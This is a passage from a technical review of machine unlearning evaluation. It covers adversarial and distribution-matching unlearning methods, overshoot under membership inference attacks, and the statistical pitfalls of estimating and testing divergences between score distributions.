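$$\min_w\;L_R(w)+\alpha\,M\big(A_{\text{val}}(w);a^*(w)\big),\qquad a^*(w)\in\arg\max_a M\big(A_{\text{train}}(w);a\big)$$

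where $L_R$ is the loss on the retain set, $a$ stands for the attack's parameters, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the attack's success receives. The main experiments use $\alpha=1$. Unlike ReMI, the method needs the retain set, but it scores forgotten and unseen examples on the same model, as in the repaired criterion.

Refitting the attack removes the unlearner's incentive to push scores as low as possible, at least when the attack can distinguish forgotten examples from unseen ones. If forgotten examples ended up with higher losses than unseen ones, a fixed attack would classify them as non-members, but a refitted attack would learn that high losses now indicate membership.

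In each epoch, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. It updates the network to reduce the loss on the retain set.
2. It runs the forget set and the test examples through the updated network to build a new auditing set.
3. It fits the attack, a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates two groups with a flat boundary.
4. It measures the attack's success and changes the network's weights to reduce it, taking into account how the fitted attack would change in response.

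The last step is the difficult one, because there is no explicit formula for the fitted SVM as a function of the network's outputs. The fit does satisfy a set of optimality conditions, which can be written as $f(A,a)=0$. If the outputs $A$ change slightly, the parameters $a$ have to move so that the conditions still hold, which gives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial A}\,dA+\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\,da=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\frac{da}{dA}=-\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A}$$

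This is the implicit function theorem. Di and colleagues swap the two matrices in their printed formula, but they use existing differentiable optimisation software for the calculation. Their printed chain rule also omits the weights' direct effect on the outputs used to measure success, which automatic differentiation would normally include.

Another problem is that the SVM in the appendix requires a boundary with every forgotten example on one side and every test example on the other, and no such boundary exists once the outputs overlap. A working version has to allow some examples to fall on the wrong side.

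Inverting the matrix takes time proportional to the cube of the size of the SVM problem. Di and colleagues rule out neural network attacks as generally too slow, because unlearning is pointless if it takes longer than retraining.

### What an adaptive attack minimises

A similar game with a neural network as the attacker shows how this approach relates to divergences. Sharma, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative Adversarial Unlearning*, take turns updating the attack and the network, without differentiating through a complete fit. For each example, their attack sees the class probabilities, the true label, and how much the outputs change when noise is added to the input. It outputs a probability of membership $A(x)$ and tries to maximise

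$$\mathbb E_{x\in F}\big[\ln A(x)\big]+\mathbb E_{x\in H}\big[\ln(1-A(x))\big]$$

while the network tries to minimise the same quantity along with its loss on the retain set. Let $p$ and $q$ be the distributions of what the attack sees for forgotten and unseen examples. The best possible attack outputs $p/(p+q)$, and substituting this into the formula gives $2\,\mathrm{JS}(p,q)-2\ln2$, where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Against a perfect attacker, the network would therefore be minimising a genuine divergence, which reaches zero only when the two distributions are equal and the attack outputs 0.5 for everything. ReMI's loss has no such property.

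Real attackers fall short of this ideal. A linear SVM, for example, detects only differences that a flat boundary can capture. Sharma and colleagues noticed that training tended to defeat the attack by adjusting the network's last layer, while the forgotten and unseen examples still differed in the features that earlier layers computed. They therefore added a second objective to make those features similar on average.

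### Does a failed attack mean the network has forgotten?

SG-Unlearn is based on the assumption that a network has forgotten an example if the auditor can't distinguish it from unseen ones. Di and colleagues defend this assumption with three arguments.

The paper begins with the common practice of measuring forgetting by accuracy on the forget set. Some examples are so easy that a network classifies them correctly without having trained on them, and others are so hard that it misclassifies them even after training, so accuracy is an unreliable sign of forgetting. The objection is sound, but an attack on the outputs can have the same problem if the forget set contains unusually easy or hard examples.

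They also point out that other researchers have used membership attacks to study how networks forget training examples, which suggests that the attacks can detect leftover traces. This supports treating a successful attack as evidence of a trace more strongly than it supports treating a failed attack as evidence that no trace exists.

Their last argument is that if a sophisticated attack can't tell the two groups apart, it is reasonable to expect the influence is gone. How reasonable this is depends on the attack, and a linear SVM with access only to outputs isn't a demanding test.

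### SG-Unlearn's results

Di and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier. These are some of their results for forgetting a random 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Random guessing gives an attack accuracy of 50%. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the losses on forgotten and test examples, so it is zero when the distributions match.

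| Method | Test accuracy | Accuracy on forget set | Attack accuracy | KS statistic | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 92.9% | 92.3% | 50.7% | 0.026 | 14.92 |
| SG-Unlearn | 89.4% | 93.5% | 52.0% | 0.048 | 1.47 |
| Training on random labels for the forget set | 92.2% | 98.1% | 52.2% | 0.099 | 0.84 |
| Further training on the retain set | 91.1% | 98.5% | 54.1% | 0.093 | 0.45 |
| Raising the loss on the forget set | 93.0% | 99.95% | 55.0% | 0.140 | 0.18 |

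SG-Unlearn brings the two loss distributions closer together than the other approximate methods do and takes about a tenth as long as retraining, but it loses 3.5 percentage points of test accuracy. Its advantage over random labels in attack accuracy is only 0.2 points, less than the variation between runs. Di and colleagues describe its KS statistic as an order of magnitude better than most of the alternatives, but in their own figures it is better by a factor of two to three.

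On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the attack's accuracy was 50.1% after SG-Unlearn and 52.5% after retraining. The attack therefore had more trouble identifying forgotten examples after SG-Unlearn than it did with a network that had never seen them. Di and colleagues also tried seven values of $\alpha$, from 0.05 to 5, and found none that consistently brought all the measures closer to their values after retraining.

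To test whether the auditor made a difference, one experiment compared $\alpha=1$ with $\alpha=0$, which leaves only further training on the retain set. With the auditor, the losses on forgotten and test examples were closer together, especially on CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. The attack was also less successful on CIFAR-100, and test accuracy improved on CIFAR-10.

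When the forget set was a whole class, the attack identified forgotten CIFAR-10 examples with 98.1% accuracy after SG-Unlearn and 99.4% after retraining. If the forget set contains only pictures of aeroplanes and the test set contains all ten classes, an attacker can separate the two by recognising aeroplanes.

### Matching the distributions directly

A natural remedy is to compare forgotten examples with unseen ones from the same classes. *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) states that, for privacy, the distribution of losses on the forget set should be as close as possible to that of losses on test examples from the same classes.

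Khan (2025), in *Leveraging Distribution Matching to Make Approximate Machine Unlearning Faster*, adds a term for this to the training loss. It uses the squared *maximum mean discrepancy*, which compares similarity within and between two sets of values. If $z,z'$ are values from the forget set and $\tilde z,\tilde z'$ values from the class-matched test set, it equals

$$\mathbb E\big[k(z,z')\big]+\mathbb E\big[k(\tilde z,\tilde z')\big]-2\,\mathbb E\big[k(z,\tilde z)\big],\qquad k(z,z')=e^{-(z-z')^2/2}$$

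Like KL divergence, this is zero only if the distributions are equal. It needs no attack model or bins, and it stays finite when the distributions don't overlap.

The way Khan prepares the losses can hide a difference between forgotten and test examples. He takes the logarithm of one plus each loss, replaces the result with a smoothed version of its rank within its own set, and converts the ranks to a bell curve. A smoothed rank depends only on the differences between values in the same set. Suppose three forgotten examples have log-losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and three test examples have 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. Both sets turn into the same three numbers, so the discrepancy is zero, although a threshold at 0.7 would separate them perfectly. Ranking all six values together would fix this.

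Khan's results are weak evidence for distribution matching. On CIFAR-10, with ResNet-18 and a random 10% of the data to forget, his method took 76 seconds, compared with 562 for ordinary further training on the retain set and 1,132 for retraining. A strong membership attack scored 51.9% on his networks, 52.5% after further training and 50.5% after retraining, where 50% is chance. On SVHN, his method did slightly worse than further training, at 54.9% against 53.7%. He also squares the retain-set loss to speed up training, so these comparisons don't show how much the matching term contributed.

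Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026), in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, match class probabilities instead of losses or attack scores. For each batch of forgotten examples, their method, ReGUn, draws held-out examples with the same mix of classes and averages the original model's predictions on them. With $q$ as this average and $p_w(\cdot\mid x)$ as the current network's prediction for a forgotten example $x$, the loss is

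$$\lambda_f\,\mathbb E_{x\in F}\big[D\big(q\,\|\,p_w(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]+\lambda_r\,L_R(w)$$

The network never trains on the held-out examples, so ReGUn avoids one of ReMI's problems. Its KL divergence is between predictions over classes, with the reference as the first argument, not between two histograms of scores.

Every forgotten example in a batch has the same target, so the objective matches an average rather than a distribution. In a batch with equal numbers from ten classes, $q$ is close to 10% for each class, even if the original model is confident about every held-out image. The objective then pulls the prediction for a forgotten cat photograph towards a nearly uniform one, although the model would normally be confident about an unseen cat. Mirlach and colleagues distinguish their target from a uniform one, but the two are similar for large mixed batches. The retain-set term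 counteracts the pull, and accuracy on the forget set stayed at 93% or higher on CIFAR-10.

One benefit of averaging is that, for random forget sets, it matters little that ReMI and ReGUn take their reference from the original model, which has trained on the forget set. When Mirlach and colleagues used a retrained model instead, the results were broadly similar, and the average prediction changed less than it did when they drew a different held-out batch. When the forget set was a whole class, however, the retrained model gave a better reference.

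They tested ReGUn with an attack that compares the network's confidence in the true label with the average confidence of four models trained without the forget set. After the network forgot a random 10% of CIFAR-10, the attack's AUC fell from 59.5% to 51.0%, compared with 50.2% for retraining, while test accuracy was 90.6% instead of 93.8%. The results were less consistent for Swin-T, a larger transformer, on the 200-class Tiny-ImageNet. With 10% of the data to forget, the AUC fell from 86.4% to 49.9%. With only 1% to forget, it fell from 87.8% to 45.1%, below the 49.8% for retraining, so the forgotten images tended to score slightly lower on the attack than images the network had never seen.

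## Did training towards the criterion match the distributions or overshoot?

ReGUn's AUC of 45.1% is a mild case of *overshoot*, in which unlearning pushes the attack scores of forgotten examples below those of examples the network has never seen. ReMI is more prone to overshoot because its loss rewards lower attack scores all the way down to zero. Sula and colleagues tested ReMI on 64 combinations of dataset, architecture and forget-set size. In 56 of them, the attack recognised fewer than half of the forgotten examples after unlearning, but the published figures don't show whether the scores matched those of held-out data or fell below them.

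### How Sula and colleagues tested ReMI

The four datasets were CIFAR-10, UTKFace, FMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags) and STL10 (photographs of animals and vehicles). On each, Sula and colleagues trained a simple convolutional network with three convolutional layers (CNN), a ResNet-18, and two larger image classifiers, Xception and VGG19. Half of each dataset went to training and testing these networks, and the other half to building the shadow-model attack. That left small training sets, from 3,250 images for STL10 to 17,500 for FMNIST. Training on so few images for 50 epochs encourages overfitting, which helps the attack. On STL10 the networks classified only about half of the test images correctly. (These are the 2024 results. Sula and colleagues later published a version with the IEEE, an engineering society, under a slightly different title.)

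The forget sets contained 1%, 10%, 25% or 50% of the training images, spread evenly over the classes. Sula and colleagues filled them with images that their fingerprinting model already classified as members with high probability. This makes some sense, because an image that the attack never recognised can't show whether unlearning worked. But people can ask for their data to be deleted whether or not an attack recognises it. Selecting images with high scores also makes the method look better than it is, because if a score was high partly by accident, almost any change to the weights will tend to lower it.

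The attack rate is the share of the forget set that the evaluation attack, a white-box one built with shadow models, called members. These are some of the results:

| Network and dataset | Share of training data forgotten | Attack rate before | Attack rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 1.00 | 0.006 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0.982 | 0.001 |
| Xception, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
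| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0.999 | 0.044 |
| CNN, FMNIST | 50% | 1.00 | 0.588 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 1.00 | 0.501 |
| VGG19, STL10 | 50% | 0.81 | 0.619 |
| VGG19, UTKFace | 50% | 0.997 | 0.765 |

The rate fell below 0.01 in 22 of the 64 cases, all with ResNet-18 or Xception. It stayed above 0.5 in eight cases, seven of them with VGG19. Sula and colleagues attribute VGG19's results to its lack of skip connections, the shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it, because networks without them have a more irregular loss surface. As they describe it, the simple CNN has no skip connections either, but its rates ended at 0.19 or lower on three of the four datasets, though a network that shallow may not need them.

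The CNN's 0.588 on FMNIST is easy to miss because Sula and colleagues give 0.0% and 3.9% as the FMNIST results in their text. Those numbers match the UTKFace column of their table.

The table gives one rate per case and no spread, although each target network was trained with 20 different seeds. The rates seem to come from single networks. For example, the smallest STL10 forget set had 40 images, and every rate for it is a multiple of 1/40, allowing for rounding. A rate of 0.15 on that set is only six images, so small differences between cases don't mean much.

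### The cost in accuracy and time

Test accuracy fell by about one percentage point on average across the 64 cases, and it changed by no more than two points in 50 of them. The four largest drops, of 10 to 12 points, were all on CIFAR-10. VGG19 dropped from 0.72 to 0.60 after forgetting 10% of the data and from 0.73 to 0.61 after forgetting 25%, although Sula and colleagues describe the largest drop as less than 10%. The CNN dropped ten points after forgetting 25%.

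When VGG19 unlearned half of its CIFAR-10 training data, its accuracy rose from 0.73 to 0.75 and its attack rate fell to 0.135, lower than for any of the smaller forget sets. The learning rate was 0.001, compared with 0.05 to 0.1 for the smaller sets. The damage to accuracy in those other runs therefore probably came from steps that were too large rather than from unlearning itself.

The timings cover only UTKFace. ReMI took 268 seconds on average, compared with 934 for retraining, but its times varied widely. Unlearning 1% of the data took about 11 seconds with ResNet-18, more than 90 times faster than retraining. Unlearning 25% with Xception took 1,124 seconds, longer than the 995 seconds for retraining. Timing began after the network was trained, so it apparently excludes fitting the fingerprinting model.

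### Why a rate near zero is ambiguous

The criterion compares two distributions, but the attack rates describe only the forget set's. Sula and colleagues report no attack rate for held-out data or for a retrained model, and no KL divergence after unlearning for any of their networks. They plot both histograms before and after unlearning in one figure, but neither the caption nor the text identifies the network or dataset.

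The attack's *false-positive rate*, the share of non-members it wrongly classifies as members, is missing. If forgotten examples look just like unseen ones, the attack should classify them as members at that same rate, not at zero.

Even a good attack can have a substantial false-positive rate. On the 100-class purchase task, Shokri and colleagues' attack found nearly all the members with a precision of 0.935, which implies that it also misclassified about 7% of non-members as members. At that rate, a perfect match on the largest CIFAR-10 forget set, which has 7,504 images, would leave about 520 of them classified as members. ResNet-18's rate of 0.001 corresponds to seven or eight images, which would be a severe overshoot if the attack's false-positive rate were 7% but a match if it were 0.1%.

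The average held-out score of 0.0005 that Sula and colleagues mention with their histograms is the only clue to which is closer. If scores average 0.0005, at most 0.1% can be above 0.5, so a rate of 0.001 could well be a match. But if every network had held-out scores that low, only 12 of the 64 attack rates would be low enough, and the other 52 networks would have forgotten too little. The average also describes scores from before unlearning, which may have changed since.

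Retrained networks appear in one comparison, on an *efficacy score* that estimates how much information a model still discloses about the forget set. Sula and colleagues treat lower scores as better and find that ReMI scored lower than retraining in various settings. But a network retrained without the forget set has no influence from it left to disclose, so scoring lower is a departure from the standard rather than an improvement.

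### How an attacker can use overshoot

Suppose that, on the unlearned model, held-out scores average 0.3 and forget-set scores average 0.1. Both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, as in the earlier examples.

An attack that calls every example with a score above 0.5 a member will flag 2.3% of the unseen examples and only 0.003% of the forgotten ones. In a table of attack rates, this network would be listed at 0.000. A network whose forgotten examples scored exactly like the unseen ones would look worse, with a rate of 0.023.

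An attacker could find out that this unlearning method pushes scores too low by training a shadow model, applying the same method to it and looking at the scores. Given a random pair of one forgotten and one unseen example, the attacker would then pick the one with the *lower* score as forgotten. The two averages are 0.2 apart, as they were when forgotten examples scored too high, so the attacker is again right about 92% of the time. The attacker has then learned that the example was in the training data and that someone wanted it removed.

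The score divergence does reflect this overshoot. It is 2 nats, the same as if the forget set's average score were 0.5. A procedure that lowered the average from 0.5 to 0.1 would have passed the target and ended up as far from it as before, while ReMI's loss at the average score would have fallen from 0.69 to 0.11.

### Overshoot in real networks

In 2019, Golatkar and colleagues observed overshoot when they compared distributions of entropy, instead of attack scores, over the retain, forget and test sets. The entropy of a network's class probabilities measures how undecided the network is. With ten classes, it ranges from zero, when the network is certain, to $\ln10\approx2.30$ nats, when every class gets a probability of 0.1.

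The original network made very confident predictions on the forget set, as it did on the rest of its training data. A network retrained without the forget set made less confident predictions on it. The noise-based methods of Golatkar and colleagues brought the confidence closer to the retrained network's. Then they tried a cruder method, which gave the forgotten examples random labels and continued training. A network trained on random labels does best on average by giving every class the same probability, so the entropies of its predictions clustered around the level of pure guessing.

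A decent classifier is confident about many ordinary unseen images, so an attacker could pick out the forgotten images by their unnatural uncertainty, perhaps more easily than before unlearning. Golatkar and colleagues call this the "Streisand effect", after Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous.

Errors on the forget set can overshoot too. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, Golatkar and colleagues made a network forget 100 images from a single class. Deleting that class from the network's final layer gave 100% error on those images, but a retrained network got only 19.3% of them wrong. They argue that unlearning should match the retrained network's error rather than maximize error.

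Hayes and colleagues observed overshoot developing as a language model unlearned. They trained Google's PaLM 2 further on 1,000 ordinary question-and-answer examples and 300 planted ones, 100 of which were strings of random characters, until it had memorised the planted examples. Then they tried to make it forget the random strings. Their per-example attack learns what each string's loss looks like after unlearning, so it can exploit a loss that is too high as well as one that is too low.

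By the second epoch of unlearning, the strings were hard to distinguish from ones the model had never seen. From the third epoch, the attack became more successful again, and by the tenth it was as successful as before unlearning. Hayes and colleagues attribute this to over-unlearning, which gives the strings such large losses that they can be distinguished from unseen ones.

Stopping earlier does not reliably prevent overshooting, because different examples need different stopping points. Hayes and colleagues tried setting a separate one for each string. They stopped unlearning a string once the model gave it a lower probability, on average, than models that had never seen it did, and ended the process when more than half of the strings had reached that point. Many strings kept becoming less probable even after they were no longer being unlearned, probably because the model was learning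 to assign a large loss to *any* random string. The attack's accuracy was still over 75% at the end.

Such traces can also reveal that a model has been through unlearning. In *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, Brimhall and colleagues set up a game in which an adversary must tell an unlearned model from a control model retrained without the forget set. The adversary succeeded against representative methods from the literature, partly by detecting unusual membership attack scores, including scores that were too low. Methods based on differential privacy, which use random noise to hide the influence of individual examples, could pass the test, but only with an extreme loss of performance.

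Deepak et al. (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, tried to identify individual forgotten examples rather than unlearned models. They tested four unlearning methods on 258 language models and identified members of the forget set with 99% accuracy in the best case. Unlearning had left those examples distinguishable from unseen ones, but the model could have forgotten them either too little or too much.

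### Rewarding low attack success

Many evaluations still treat a lower attack rate as always better. Hayes and colleagues describe two uses of much the same attack. Some researchers compare its success on the forget set with its success against a retrained model, and aim to make the two equal. Others count how many forgotten examples the attack classifies as non-members, and aim for as many as possible.

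*Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) takes the latter approach. Its method scores 0.99 on CIFAR-100, meaning that the attack classified 99% of the forgotten examples as non-members, and the paper treats this as evidence of effective removal. That may be right, but under this convention a score of 1.00 would count as better, even if a retrained model scored 0.95. Hardan, Taratynova and colleagues (2025) likewise report a reduction of 0.202 in their membership attack measure as a success for *Forget-MI*, an unlearning method presented at a medical imaging conference. Reducing the measure is an improvement only until it reaches the retrained model's level.

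*SoK* (2026) avoids the problem by using a signed difference, subtracting the attack's success rate on a retrained model from its rate on the unlearned one. A positive result means some leakage remains, and a negative one can reveal overshoot. The experiments used images altered to make them hard to learn from, and the attack targeted the clean versions. None of the three unlearning methods consistently brought the attack's success rate down to the retrained model's level.

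The criterion of Sula and colleagues captures more than a difference between two rates, because it penalises any mismatch between the score distributions, in either direction. Their loss lacks this advantage because it rewards ever lower scores.

Even the criterion can miss overshoot if the attack gives almost every unseen example a score near zero. Suppose unlearning pushes all the forgotten examples into the lowest bin of the histogram. If that bin holds 2.3% of the held-out scores, the divergence is $\ln(1/0.023)\approx3.8$ nats. If it holds 99.5% of them, as it could with the held-out average of 0.0005, the divergence is about 0.005. A forgotten photograph with an abnormally high loss would then get nearly the same score as an ordinary unseen one, although an entropy plot like Golatkar and colleagues' might still separate them.

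## Why is a divergence of exactly zero hard to reach and to measure?

If Sula and colleagues had calculated the divergence for their unlearned networks, they would almost certainly have got a value above zero, even for a network that met the criterion perfectly. Two samples from the same distribution rarely give identical histograms, and any difference between them makes the calculated divergence positive.

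### How large an estimate chance produces

Suppose an evaluator scores $n$ forgotten and $m$ held-out examples on the unlearned model and sorts the scores into $k$ bins. Let $\hat P(i)$ and $\hat Q(i)$ be the shares of the two samples that fall in bin $i$. The simplest estimate, known as the *plug-in* estimate, puts these shares into the formula for the KL divergence:

$$\hat D=\sum_i \hat P(i)\,\ln\frac{\hat P(i)}{\hat Q(i)}$$

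Now suppose that the two true distributions are equal, with a share $p_i$ in bin $i$, and write $d_i=\hat P(i)-\hat Q(i)$ for the accidental difference. When the differences are small, the logarithm is about $d_i/\hat P(i)+d_i^2/2\hat P(i)^2$, so

$$\hat D\approx\sum_i d_i+\frac12\sum_i\frac{d_i^2}{\hat P(i)}\approx\frac12\sum_i\frac{d_i^2}{p_i}$$

The first sum vanishes because both sets of shares add up to 1. The share of $n$ examples that fall in bin $i$ has variance $p_i(1-p_i)/n$, and the variances of two independent samples add, so the average of $d_i^2$ is $p_i(1-p_i)(1/n+1/m)$. Substituting this gives

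$$\mathbb E[\hat D]\approx\frac12\left(\frac1n+\frac1m\right)\sum_i(1-p_i)=\frac{k-1}{2}\left(\frac1n+\frac1m\right)$$

The chance level depends on the number of bins and the sample sizes, but not on the shape of the distribution.

Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, derive the whole distribution of the estimate for use in monitoring credit-risk models. It is approximately a chi-square variable with $k-1$ degrees of freedom, multiplied by $\frac12(1/n+1/m)$. In 10,000 simulated pairs of samples with 10 bins, the estimates averaged 0.0091 nats, compared with a predicted 0.0090. (Karasan and Hekimoğlu give the sample size as 500, but by their formula both figures fit samples of 1,000.)

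The smallest forget set of Sula and colleagues had 40 images and the largest had 8,753. If the test images for the same datasets serve as held-out data, the formula gives these values:

| Forgotten | Held-out | Bins | Average estimate by chance | Value that chance exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3,250 | 20 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 3,250 | 5 | 0.051 | 0.12 |
| 8,753 | 17,500 | 20 | 0.0016 | 0.0026 |
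| 8,753 | 17,500 | 5 | 0.0003 | 0.0008 |

With 20 bins, an estimate of 0.2 nats could easily arise by chance for the small set, but it would be overwhelming evidence of a difference for the large one. Collecting more held-out data would barely lower the estimate expected by chance for the small set, because almost all of it comes from having only 40 forgotten images.

The 0.24 figure is rough because 40 examples in 20 bins average only two per bin, whereas Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend an expected count of at least five in every bin and at least 400 examples in each sample. Agrawal (2019), in *Finite-Sample Concentration of the Multinomial in Relative Entropy*, proves that the average divergence is at most $(k-1)/n$ for any sample size when the reference distribution is known exactly. That limit is 0.475 nats here, twice the value from the approximation.

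Subtracting the chance level from the estimate removes most of the bias. The random variation remains, with a standard deviation of about 0.08 nats for the small set, so the corrected estimate can be negative.

### Empty bins and overconfident attacks

The derivation assumed small differences, but a single forgotten example in a bin with no held-out scores makes the plug-in estimate infinite, even if the true divergence is zero. Bu, Zou and colleagues (2016) point out in *Estimation of KL Divergence* that the estimate's average is therefore infinite too.

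Smoothing avoids an infinite estimate by adding a constant $c$ to every held-out count before the shares are calculated. The choice of $c$ can then determine the result. Suppose that before unlearning, all 40 images to be forgotten fall in the top one of 20 bins and none of the 3,250 held-out images do. With $c=1$ the estimate is $\ln(3270/1)\approx8.1$ nats, and with $c=0.01$ it is about 12.7. A reported drop from 12.7 to 0.3 after unlearning would mostly reflect the smoothing.

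Bu and colleagues prove that no estimator of the divergence works reliably for all pairs of distributions. For example, suppose half of the forget set scores high. The divergence is 6.2 nats if one held-out example in a million scores high, and 9.7 nats if one in a billion does. A sample of 3,250 held-out examples will almost certainly contain no high scores in either case, so the data can't distinguish the two. If the ratio $P(i)/Q(i)$ never exceeds some limit, their smoothed estimate becomes accurate, but the held-out sample has to be much larger than the number of bins times that limit.

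An overconfident attack concentrates scores near 0 and 1, which makes empty bins likely. Sula and colleagues observed an average held-out score of 0.0005, so at most 1% of held-out scores can lie outside the lowest of 20 equal-width bins. If exactly 1% do, and all 40 forgotten images fall in the lowest bin, the estimate is 0.01 nats. Moving just one forgotten image to a bin with two of the 3,250 held-out images raises the estimate to 0.08 nats, and moving it to an empty bin makes the estimate infinite.

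Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend *equal-frequency* bins for skewed data. An evaluator could choose the boundaries so that each of 20 bins contains 5% of the held-out scores. Then every bin contains held-out scores, the ratio can't exceed 20, and the estimate can't exceed $\ln20\approx3.0$ nats. The bins are narrow where held-out scores are dense, so they can also show differences among scores close to zero. But like any coarse histogram, this one can hide differences that finer bins would show.

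Equal-frequency bins can't separate scores that are exactly tied. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a computer rounds a probability $s$ to exactly 1 once its log-odds, $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, exceed about 17. Saving the attack's log-odds before it converts them to probabilities avoids many of these ties. Using log-odds doesn't change the true divergence, because the conversion is one-to-one.

### Estimates without a histogram

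*Nearest-neighbour* estimates need no bins. For each forgotten score, they compare the distance to the closest other forgotten score with the distance to the closest held-out score. The second distance tends to be larger if held-out scores are scarce near that score. Averaging the logarithm of the ratio of the second distance to the first, with a correction for the sample sizes, gives an estimate of the divergence. The method assumes smooth distributions, and tied scores make it fail because the logarithm of a zero distance is infinite.

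*Density-ratio* methods estimate the ratio $P/Q$ directly, without first estimating $P$ and $Q$. They can use the identity

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\max_g\Big\{\mathbb E_P[g]-\mathbb E_Q[e^g]+1\Big\}$$

where the maximum is at $g=\ln(P/Q)$. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, fit the ratio on one part of the data and estimate the divergence on the rest. Since any other $g$ gives a smaller value, an imperfect fit underestimates the KL divergence on average when the evaluator tests it on fresh examples. The upward bias of the histogram disappears, but a forget set of 40 leaves only 20 examples for each step. The accuracy guarantee of Ribero and colleagues also requires the true ratio to stay between two positive limits, so rare scores remain a problem.

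Another option is to measure the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is finite even with empty bins. Karasan and Hekimoğlu show that its chance level is a quarter of the KL divergence's, or about 0.06 nats for the small set with 20 bins. It also kept the false-alarm rate closer to its target in small samples. With samples of 200 and 1,000 and a target of 5%, the rate was 7.1% for the KL divergence and 4.3% for the Jensen-Shannon divergence. But the two divergences measure different things, and the KL divergence can be infinite even when the Jensen-Shannon divergence is close to zero.

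### Comparing the estimate with chance

*Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?* (Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright, 2017) proves that no finite number of examples can reliably distinguish equal distributions from ones whose KL divergence exceeds a given threshold. Suppose one forget-set score in 10,000 falls in a region that held-out scores never reach. The divergence is then infinite, but a sample of 40 forgotten examples will miss that region 99.6% of the time.

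Evaluators can still ask whether their estimate is larger than chance would produce. A *permutation test* answers this without the chi-square approximation:

1. Calculate the estimate from the real forgotten and held-out scores.
2. Pool all the scores, then randomly relabel $n$ of them "forgotten" and the other $m$ "held-out".
3. Calculate the estimate again with the shuffled labels.
4. Repeat the shuffling many times and count how often the shuffled estimate is at least as large as the real one.

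If the two distributions are equal, the estimate from the real labels should be equally likely to take any rank among those from shuffled labels. If $b$ out of $w$ shuffles give an estimate at least as large as the real one, the p-value is $(b+1)/(w+1)$. For example, 12 such shuffles out of 999 give a p-value of 0.013. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that this formula is exact under certain conditions on how the shuffles are drawn. Many software packages calculate $b/w$ instead, which can be zero. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) shows that this understates the p-value and often produces too many false alarms.

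The shuffled estimates contain the same bias as the real one, so the evaluator doesn't have to subtract it. Infinite estimates are still a problem, because an infinite real estimate ties with every shuffled estimate that is also infinite. Smoothing or the Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this. If the evaluator uses the held-out scores to choose the bins, the evaluator has to choose them again after each shuffle.

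The test also requires forgotten and unseen examples to be interchangeable when their distributions are equal. An attack trained on the same examples it later scores can violate this requirement by memorising which ones were members. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) guards against a similar problem by setting its attack's threshold on data kept separate from the final evaluation.

### A high p-value does not show equality

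If the permutation test gives a p-value of 0.4, the evaluator has failed to find a difference, perhaps because the sample was too small. Karasan and Hekimoğlu simulated two normal distributions whose averages were a quarter of a standard deviation apart, which gives a true KL divergence of 0.031 nats. Their KL test detected the difference 32% of the time with 200 examples from each distribution and 97% of the time with 1,000 from each.

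Research on language models often treats a high p-value as a sign of success. *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark in which models must forget facts about invented authors, compares an unlearned model with one trained without those facts. For each question, it calculates a ratio from the probabilities that each model gives to correct and incorrect answers. Its "forget quality" is the p-value of a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the two models' ratios. *TOFU* describes this p-value as a measure of confidence that the distributions are the same, but a p-value can't measure that, because its calculation assumes they are the same.

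By the formula in *TOFU*, the test finds a difference at the 5% level if the largest gap between the cumulative distributions exceeds 0.136 with 200 answers from each model, or 0.304 with 40 from each. A model with a gap of 0.2 would therefore fail the test with 200 answers and pass it with 40.

*DP2Unlearning* (2025) nevertheless treats a p-value of at least 0.05 as a sign of good forgetting. *Nullify* (2026) reports p-values of 0.96 and 0.58 on two forget sets as evidence that its method makes a model indistinguishable from a retrained one. If the distributions were equal, every p-value between 0 and 1 would be about equally likely, so 0.96 is no better than 0.58. *CLEAR* (2024), a benchmark that adds pictures of the invented authors, found that the p-value sometimes failed to reflect differences in the data, and switched to a Jensen-Shannon distance.

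To show that two distributions are close, an evaluator has to start from the assumption that their difference exceeds a stated tolerance, and then find enough evidence to reject it. This is called an *equivalence test*, and a small sample makes it harder to pass. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, use equivalence tests to support their claim that three ways of choosing which weights to update give the same results. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) sets a tolerance of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 when comparing unlearned language models with the same models before the fine-tuning that unlearning was meant to undo. On one measure the averages were 1.0 and 0.979, well within the tolerance, but the test didn't establish equivalence.

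Proving closeness can require much more data than detecting a difference. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) studies total variation distance from a known reference distribution over $k$ bins. Distinguishing a distribution equal to the reference from one at least a given distance away takes a number of examples proportional to $\sqrt k$. If the test must also accept distributions within half that distance, the number is proportional to $k/\log k$. The difference is small for 20 bins but about tenfold for 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

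### Why training stops short of zero

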